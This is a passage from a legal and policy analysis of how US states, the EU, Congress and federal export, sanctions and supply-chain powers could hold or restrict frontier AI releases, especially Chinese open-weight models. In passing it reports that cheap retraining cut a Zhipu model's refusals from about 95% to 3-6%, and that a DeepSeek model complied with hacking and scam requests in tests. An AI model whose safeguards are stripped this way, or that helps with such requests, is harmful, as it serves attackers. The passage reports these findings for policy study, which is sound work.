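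The revenue threshold matters because the main civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers. If Z.ai trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and ignored both acts, it would break its duty to publish a transparency report, but neither state's attorney general could fine it under those provisions.

If Z.ai counted as large, an attorney general could sue for penalties, and New York's office could add its daily fine after a hearing, but a state would have trouble collecting either from a company with no US presence. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so customers could see that Z.ai was missing. An attorney general might seek a court order under the state's general laws on unlawful business conduct, but the court would be more likely to order the company to file the missing document than to withdraw the model.

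New York could not use the RAISE Act to hold an American cloud company responsible for a Chinese model that it only hosts. The act's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also seems to exclude a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model, unless that company itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

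The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act sets no minimum revenue. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, although providers of some open-source models that do not pose systemic risk are exempt. Unlike the three states, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would still have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no European business, and it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

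### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The bill closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create a national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Those duties include publishing model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and limits, and maintaining a risk-management framework.

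The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require frontier companies to have the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency after release. OpenAI and Anthropic can already do this with models on their own servers. But nobody can shut down every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so if the duty covered those copies, a developer could comply only by not publishing the weights. The bill would then in effect place a permanent hold on open-weight releases by every company it covered.

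Moran also introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Like the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, this would give officials better information but not necessarily the authority to act on it.

### The statements of November 30

On November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter limits on advanced AI and cited their own recent pauses, as Grande (2026) reported for Law360. Only Anthropic's Amodei said the government should enforce those limits.

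In the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, the government could then block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a "defined administrative process". His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already called for government power to block unsafe releases.

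Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. Without adequate safeguards, a company could not train or deploy models above capability levels set by a regulator. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred this to a limit on computing power. The ban on deployment without adequate safeguards and the power to block a model would both create compulsory release holds.

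Officials would decide whether to block each model separately, so a hold could still apply to a single company. But the company would know what officials were testing for and how to respond. A court could also review whether the decision was arbitrary, unless Congress exempted it from ordinary review, as it did export controls.

Amodei appears to want the rules to cover American developers. In September he favoured regulating "all US frontier AI companies", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. He would restrain Chinese developers by other means, including three bills that Mowshowitz lists. He also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules.

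Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a less specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and require developers to prove that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Regulators would therefore need a common method before they could use it as a legal threshold.

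Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce these standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them. OpenAI had been somewhat clearer in September. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI supported a role for state laws and a federal framework, and said discussions of common standards should cover both open and closed models.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

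David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stoking fear about AI as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, UA.News reports. Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading companies shape its rules to suit themselves. The American Conservative argues that a company like Anthropic can afford compliance costs that would ruin a new competitor. It also objects that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to him and his company. That objection would be more serious if a bad evaluation could block a rival's model.

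Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced the rules. According to Rewind 93.5, Illinois legislators changed the audit provisions partly in response to its concerns. In October, a draft federal bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. Neither fact shows that the rules are bad, since legislators normally consult the companies they regulate, but the regulation Amodei asks for will also bind his competitors.

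The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public and many voters distrust the industry. That makes capture harder, but it could still happen, because the details that favour one company may be too technical for the public to notice.

The state laws do little to protect Anthropic from new competitors, because their thresholds exempt smaller developers from some requirements. A start-up with $20 million in revenue does not need an Illinois auditor or a California risk framework, even if it trains a frontier model. Its main duties are to publish a short report at each release and to report serious incidents, which are unlikely to ruin it.

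Amodei's federal plan could have a larger effect, depending on where Congress sets its thresholds. Mandatory tests before training would take up a start-up's time as well as its money. But the waiting period would probably slow the leaders most, because they have the most powerful models to build on.

### Three equal models

Suppose that in June 2027 a large American laboratory, an American start-up and Z.ai each release a model with the same abilities. Each trained its model from scratch with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and each makes it available throughout the United States and the EU. The laboratory has billions of dollars in revenue, while the other two have less than $500 million.

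| Rule | US laboratory | US start-up | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Full duties, with penalties | Basic reports, no civil penalty for missing them | Same as the start-up |
| New York RAISE Act | Full duties and a disclosure statement, with penalties | Basic reports, no civil penalty for missing them | Same as the start-up |
| Illinois SB 315 | Full duties, with audits from 2028 | Basic reports, no audit | Same as the start-up |
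| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Duties for a large developer | Duties for a smaller developer | Depends on the final definition of a developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Must be able to shut the model down | Same, if it counts as a frontier company | Depends on the final definition of a developer |
| Amodei's proposal | Covered, and the government could block the model | Covered if it counts as a frontier company | Outside a rule for US companies |
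| OpenAI's proposal | Shared standards, no named enforcer | Same | Same |

If the start-up had instead fine-tuned Z.ai's published model using a small amount of computing power, it would not count as a frontier developer under California or New York law, even though its model would be just as capable.

The laboratory could then complain, as Anthropic did in June, that it alone faces penalties for a capability that others also have. Its case would be weaker than Anthropic's, because the legislatures set the revenue threshold in advance and the start-up would face the same penalties if it grew large enough. But someone looking for a model to misuse could still choose any of the three.

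## What US law can require of a developer in China

Z.ai's model in that example has the same abilities as the American laboratory's, so the Commerce Department might want to hold back both. It could write to Z.ai as it wrote to Anthropic, but the letter would have legal force only if something connected the model, the company or its staff to the United States. Z.ai would have a reason to obey only if refusing could harm the company.

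### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules for conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to make people comply. A country may make rules for conduct abroad when it has a recognised connection to that conduct, for example because its own citizens are involved or the conduct has serious effects at home. But its officials may not search an office or arrest anybody in another country without that country's consent.

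The *Lotus* case (1927) illustrates the difference between applying a law to conduct abroad and enforcing it there. A French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when his ship reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed the prosecution, but Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest him. An American prosecutor can likewise charge an executive in Beijing but must wait for the executive to travel, as Huawei's chief financial officer did in 2018, when Canada arrested her at the United States' request.

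American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress did so in the Export Control Reform Act, which covers re-exports and in-country transfers by foreign persons. But the act covers only items subject to US jurisdiction and certain activities of US persons, so US officials' concern about a Chinese developer's model does not by itself bring the developer under the act.

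The government often enforces these rules against a company it can reach more easily. Seagate, a hard drive maker with its main operations in California, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence. The government can sometimes pressure the foreign company directly, too. In 2018 Commerce cut off ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company, from American parts, and within weeks ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. It regained access by paying $1 billion and replacing its board. ZTE gave in because it could not make its products without American components, but an AI developer that already has its chips can keep training for some time.

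### What connects a foreign company to US export law

An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. A dealer in Singapore who resells an American server to a buyer in Beijing is re-exporting it and may need a licence from BIS. A foreign product can also be subject to the EAR if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25%.

The foreign direct product rule covers some goods with no American parts. It applies to specified items made abroad directly from certain US technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. For example, a Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's advanced chips with American tools, so BIS can require a licence to sell them from Taiwan to China. In 2020, BIS used a version of this rule to cut Huawei's access to foreign-made chips.

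Some US rules apply to US persons even when no American item is involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. BIS restricts the help they can give with weapons of mass destruction, foreign military intelligence, and advanced chipmaking in China.

US authorities can do the most when a developer has a place of business in the United States. Goods and unpublished technology there are generally subject to the EAR, courts can order a local subsidiary to act, and officials can seize its money if it refuses.

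### Whether training on American chips is enough

Training a model on Nvidia chips does not seem to make the model subject to the EAR, though one could argue that it does because the chips themselves are. Under the ordinary direct product rule, the item must be produced by US technology or software, or by a plant derived from it. A chip is a physical product that runs the developer's code on the developer's data.

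The better version of the argument treats the data centre as the plant and the weights as its product. BIS adopted this view in January 2025 by writing a new rule, which suggests, but does not prove, that officials did not think the existing rules covered foreign weights.

The new rule was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list under a new entry, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. According to Perkins Coie, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination. BIS used computing power as a proxy for a model's performance.

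BIS did not require a licence for open weights or, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, for closed models weaker than the best open one. A Chinese developer could therefore have reduced the number of American models that needed a licence by releasing a stronger open model.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the direct product rule for weights, which had three conditions. The weights had to fit ECCN 4E091. They had to be produced by a plant outside the United States, or by a major component of one. And that plant or component had to consist of advanced chips or computers that were subject to the EAR. King & Spalding said the rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. The rule also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions of such weights.

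A Chinese company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Shanghai. If it had trained the same model in Shanghai and kept the weights there for its own use, it would have needed no licence, because there would have been no export, re-export or transfer. If it had trained the model on rented computers in Virginia, its American cloud provider would have had to ask whether it meant to take the model abroad, since under AGORA's text such training is a warning sign of an unlicensed export.

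In all three cases, the company could have sold access to the model worldwide. BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access through apps and APIs. The company could also have published the weights, since the rule's security guidelines exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The rule went further than any other BIS control on foreign models, but it regulated the movement of unpublished weights and would not have let officials delay a Chinese release.

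The threshold would also have missed the best-known Chinese models of the time, including DeepSeek's V3. Zhipu reported that GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or a fifteenth of the threshold.

### The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule

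On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The rule remained law for another eighteen months, although many people treated it as already rescinded.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on May 12, notes that Commerce had published two versions. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the website version but "initiated" one in the PDF. It told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

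BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrawn it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the draft as rescinding portions of the Diffusion Rule.

GAO accepted that the rescission of the Diffusion Rule was not final, but it decided that Commerce's policy of never enforcing the regulation against anyone was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent the policy to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that the government has five years to bring a case. A prosecution seemed unlikely, because companies could say they had relied on Commerce's announcement.

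So US regulations still included a control on closed weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a month later, but he did not rely on it. It would have been an awkward basis for the order, because his department had called the rule ill-conceived and BIS had written it not to restrict ordinary use of a model.

Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, when it issued the rule on overseas data centres. The Federal Register citation is 91 FR 74970 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The repeal included the old rule's country tiers and its programme for approved data centres (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS noted in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

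The repeal also removed the direct product rule for weights. BIS could write another without consulting the public first. Until it does, there is no good basis for saying that a model trained in China is subject to the EAR just because it was trained on American chips.

### What the Entity List forbids

If US law can't reach the model, the government can still restrict what its developer buys, usually by adding the developer to the Entity List. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can list a foreign company without a conviction or court order if they have specific facts suggesting that it acts against US national security or foreign policy.

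Once a company is listed, nobody, American or foreign, may send it the items covered by its entry without a licence. Many entries cover every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary ones that need no licence for most buyers in China, such as an office computer or unpublished business software. Officials usually review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

Despite the listing, Americans may buy the company's products, pay it, invest in it and download its models, unless another rule forbids it. The company can also download published American software, including the free tools many developers use to train models, because published software is generally not subject to the EAR.

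Using the company's online service requires more care, because users send information to the company as well as receive it. If an American engineer pastes her employer's unpublished source code into a listed company's chatbot, the transfer could require a licence, because the code is subject to the EAR even if it does nothing sensitive. Running the company's downloaded model on her own computer avoids the problem, because no code is sent to the company.

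Which company in the group receives the code may matter. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends a listing to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties (BIS, 2025). It then suspended the rule for a year, with the suspension ending on November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). During the suspension, a subsidiary that was not itself listed could receive American goods on its own account, but a seller who knew the goods would go on to the listed parent still needed a licence.

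### Zhipu's releases after its listing

BIS put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that their AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the accusation and said the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had itself mastered the core technology of large models.

Being on the Entity List does not require Zhipu to stop publishing models, and the company has kept releasing them. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in between. This is good evidence that adding a developer to the Entity List does not act as a release hold.

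GLM-5.2's release is much weaker evidence that the listing had no effect, because nobody knows how good the model would have been, or when it would have appeared, if Zhipu could have bought American chips freely. The company may have used chips it already owned or rented others abroad. It may also have paid more for its hardware, or spent months adapting its software to Chinese chips. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image model it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Zhipu may no longer need American chips, or it may have preferred them and been unable to get enough.

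The effect of the listing itself is especially hard to isolate because the most important restriction, the licence requirement for the most advanced chips, already applied to Chinese companies whether or not they were listed. DeepSeek was not on the Entity List, yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

### Why a listing would matter to DeepSeek

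The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration was considering similar penalties for DeepSeek, which would stop the company from buying American technology. That June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. These accusations resemble BIS's grounds for listing Zhipu, but officials did not list DeepSeek.

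Trade diplomacy could plausibly explain why DeepSeek is not on the Entity List. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, part of the Entity List system, as a concession in its autumn 2025 trade truce with China. Officials willing to do that might well have hesitated to add China's most famous AI company to the list. If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of how dangerous they think it is.

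A listing would change less for DeepSeek than one might expect, because the company already needs a licence for advanced chips, but it would make that licence harder to get. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. One condition is that the sale must not violate the controls on particular users (Federal Register, 2026). DeepSeek can therefore apply through this route as long as it stays off the list, while a listed company such as Zhipu faces a further barrier. A listing would also cut DeepSeek off from everyday American goods and unpublished software.

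### What financial sanctions would add

The Treasury could go further than Commerce by putting a developer on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. This would freeze the company's property in the United States and bar US persons from almost all dealings with it. An American firm could no longer pay for Z.ai's API, host its service, process its card payments or sell it advertising. The Entity List permits all of these, as long as no controlled item goes to the company.

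Businesses outside the United States would probably reduce their dealings with the developer too. Many foreign banks refuse sanctioned customers, even when their own law allows the business, because they need access to dollars. The sanctions would also automatically cover any company in which the developer owns 50% or more. Zhipu might suffer more than DeepSeek, because it has public shareholders and has been trying to sell its services abroad.

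The Treasury needs a legal basis to sanction a foreign developer. It usually relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires the president to declare an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. One existing emergency covers malicious cyber activity. A separate 2023 law allows sanctions on foreigners who steal important American trade secrets. Publishing a capable model fits neither description by itself, so officials would have to show that the developer had done something more, such as hacking or theft, or the president would have to declare a new emergency.

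The Treasury can take milder financial measures. It can stop Americans from trading the shares of companies it links to China's military, and since January 2025 it has barred some new American investment in Chinese companies that develop very large AI models. These measures would make it harder for a developer to raise money but would not affect its customers.

Sanctions resemble an order to hold a release only if the Treasury uses them to bargain. It could offer to lift them if a developer promises to test its models or delay publishing them, much as Commerce lifted its order after Anthropic made commitments. But Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to win back. A developer that earns most of its money in China would gain less from having sanctions lifted, and the Chinese government might forbid it to make the promise.

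### Four Chinese developers

The following cases all involve a Chinese developer that is not on any list and plans to publish a powerful model. They differ in what connects the developer to the United States.

If a Chinese developer trains its model in China on Huawei's Ascend chips, the connection to US law is the foreign direct product rule, because BIS believes the chips probably depend on American design software or manufacturing tools. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS initially said in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS published an updated press release three days later. In it, BIS warned of the risks of using such chips but no longer declared every use a violation.

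The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to use or deal in an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone broke the rules in making or shipping it. BIS therefore has a legal argument against the developer, but little chance of enforcing the prohibition in China. Beijing responded by warning that anyone who helped carry out the guidance might break Chinese law. Even if the developer did violate the prohibition, the violation would concern the chips and would not make the model subject to the EAR.

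A developer that trains on lawfully bought Nvidia chips is in a different position, although its connection to US law is still the chips. Nvidia says DeepSeek used lawfully bought H800s, a weaker version that American companies could sell to China until late 2023. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a company headquartered in China needs a licence to use newer chips anywhere in the world. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that it still enforced this requirement, which is older than the Diffusion Rule. It also said that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using equipment they already had.

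The developer must follow any conditions attached to its licence. The January policy, for instance, requires buyers to screen customers who use the chips remotely. BIS could conceivably also require buyers to submit their models for testing before release. A developer might agree to this to get the chips, and BIS could refuse the next shipment if the developer broke that condition. This would be the closest thing to an American release hold on a Chinese company, but it would depend entirely on how much the company wanted more chips.

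If the developer serves users from a cloud in the United States, the connections are the location of the servers and the American company that runs them. Unpublished weights stored in Virginia are in the United States, so sending them abroad again is an export, even to the company that made them. BIS could send an "is informed" letter to the cloud provider, which would almost certainly obey. It could not rely simply on the provider's supply of computing power, which BIS's earlier advice on cloud services had left outside the EAR, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. (BIS departed from that advice in November for large data centres abroad.)

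US authorities could therefore make the service hard to run from the United States, but the developer could move it to servers elsewhere. The developer could also publish the weights, and the export rules for unpublished technology would then no longer apply to them.

The last developer employs American engineers in Beijing. Their status as US persons places duties on them rather than on the company. They need a licence to help it build a system for Chinese military intelligence, but they may generally help it build a commercial chatbot, provided they don't bring unpublished technology from a former employer in California. BIS can also write to an individual engineer and forbid certain work that it considers too close to weapons or military intelligence. The engineer would have good reason to comply, because she probably has a bank account, a family or a future career in the United States.

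BIS used this method on the chip industry in October 2022, when it restricted American support for advanced Chinese factories. Some companies quickly withdrew their American staff. A Chinese laboratory could lose some valuable people under a similar rule for AI, but its remaining engineers could still finish and publish the model.

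## Restricting models whose weights are already public

Once a Chinese laboratory has published a model's weights, US officials can no longer hold the release or recall the copies. But many of the companies that host, sell and use those copies are in the United States and subject to US law.

### What happens to the files

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a site such as Hugging Face, an American platform where anyone can download models. Other people then upload copies elsewhere, including to ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, or share them over peer-to-peer networks that have no central server.

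Storing a copy of a model is cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. People often compress a model by rounding its weights, which makes it slightly less accurate. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Running it at a useful speed, though, takes many expensive chips, which few people outside companies and universities own. Smaller models can run on a laptop.

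Compression also makes copies harder to recognise, because a filter that looks for exact duplicates of the original file will miss the compressed version. Retraining and renaming a model can hide its origin from customers too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model in March and later disclosed that it had built it on Kimi (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Developers outside the United States also build on Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both use Alibaba's Qwen as a base (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

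The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare the problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that a model's derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

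Retraining can also remove a model's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of an assessment in the House report, Zhipu's newest open-weight model at first refused roughly 95% of certain requests, but only 3 to 6% after retraining that cost an estimated $4,400.

A recall would fail even if Zhipu cooperated, because officials would have to find every copy and criminals have no reason to give theirs up. A ban on hosting or using a model could still change what most legitimate businesses do, since companies such as banks and cloud providers have auditors, customers and a lot to lose, but criminals would still be able to get the model.

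### The export exclusion for published software

The EAR do not cover published software or technology. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as when it is posted on a public website. GLM-5.2 qualifies because its MIT licence lets anyone copy and share it.

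Kimi K3 is a slightly harder case. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, its licence requires a company whose model-hosting business has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The exclusion probably still applies, because this condition limits who may sell access to the model and doesn't stop people from copying the files. But BIS could call the condition a restriction on dissemination.

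BIS wrote the exclusion and can amend it. The exclusion already has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one, added in 2020, for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make a gun. BIS could add a third for the weights of models that can write working exploits, reasoning that such models, like those files, are close to usable weapons.

Such an exception would let BIS restrict an American website that sends the weights abroad. It would do little about a company in Chicago that downloads a Chinese model and uses it there, because neither downloading the model nor running it in the United States is an export. The exception would also raise a free-speech problem that BIS faced over encryption.

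### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers imports as well as exports. After declaring an emergency, the president can prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. But the 1988 Berman Amendment, now 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress broadened the protection in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

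No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. The list of examples is open-ended, and people publish and share weights files in digital form. The government would reply that people use the file as a tool and do not read or watch it. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as covering material that already exists. On that reading, it is more likely to protect a download than a subscription to a Chinese company's API, whose answers do not exist until the customer asks for them.

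The government lost two cases over this limit in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA. It argued that it was only restricting business dealings with the company. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, finding that they would at least indirectly stop people from exchanging videos and other information. Those rulings concerned what users posted on TikTok, so they do not establish that the same protection covers the app's own code or a model's weights.

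The Berman Amendment limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. Congress could pass a separate statute on Chinese models, as it did for TikTok in 2024, and that statute would have to comply only with the Constitution.

### Commerce's supply-chain powers

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using information technology from suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China. Commerce must find that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Harvard Law Review considered the order a poor basis for restricting foreigners' access to Fable 5 because it was designed for imports. That design makes it much better suited to restricting Americans' use of a Chinese model.

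*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Commerce could use the order to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending users' requests to Chinese APIs. One precedent it cites is from June 2024, when Commerce banned antivirus software from a single company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence services. Commerce could make a similar finding about Moonshot.

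The comparison with Kaspersky is weaker for copies already in use. Commerce stopped Kaspersky from selling and updating its software in the United States but did not penalise people who kept using it. Antivirus software loses much of its value within weeks without updates, but an open-weight model keeps working, and its American users can improve it themselves.

The other precedent covers a whole class of technology. In January 2025 Commerce published a rule on connected vehicles, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). It restricts certain communications hardware and driving software from any Chinese or Russian supplier. A company may apply for permission to make a prohibited transaction if it can reduce the risk (eCFR). A rule on AI could likewise ban Chinese models in power stations while allowing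 them in customer service.

However, the vehicle rule does not cover open-source software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*. Commerce could leave that exclusion out of an AI rule, but officials would then have to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before it no longer counts as Chinese.

The supply-chain order is also limited to transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Moonshot clearly has such an interest if a cloud company signs a separate agreement to sell Kimi K3. Z.ai's interest in a copy of GLM-5.2 is less obvious, since it receives no payment and its licence lets the user do almost anything. Z.ai may still own a copyright in the weights, but it is unclear whether copyright protects numbers produced by training.

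The order also rests on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment applies to it. Courts can review a supply-chain ban for arbitrariness, which they ordinarily cannot do with an export control, so Commerce would need evidence about the models it wanted to ban.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It also reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. The CrowdStrike result is a good reason to keep R1 away from sensitive software, but it is much less relevant to whether a hotel chain should be allowed to use GLM for translation.

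### Bans on government systems

A government can restrict its own use of a model more easily than other people's. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer. The section also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the Pentagon must remove such systems from its devices, and that the Secretary of Defense may grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research. Section 6604 orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek too, Legis1 reports.

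How the act treats other Chinese developers is less clear. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises "covered artificial intelligence" as AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer and associated entities. It describes a separate category of companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence. Z.ai is Chinese and on the Entity List, so a defence contractor would be wise to assume that the ban includes GLM.

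Civilian agencies have more freedom. In June 2025, members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would generally stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies like DeepSeek, according to MeriTalk. The House committees were still recommending a ban across federal systems in November 2026, which suggests that none was in force. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations. An agency that wants to exclude a supplier without waiting for Congress could try 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the procurement law the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

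In early 2025 the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia also barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices. These bans do not stop private businesses from using DeepSeek, and they do not clearly cover an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. A broader state ban would probably face a court challenge. Montana passed a law in 2023 banning TikTok for everyone in the state, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect, partly on free-speech grounds.

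### Whether weights are speech

In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials had very broad discretion to refuse a licence and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

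The ruling is not binding precedent. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him he could export the code in a printed book without a licence but would need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The rules had changed by then, and the court sent the case back to the lower court without striking them down. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do, and that national security could outweigh the programmer's interest in speaking.

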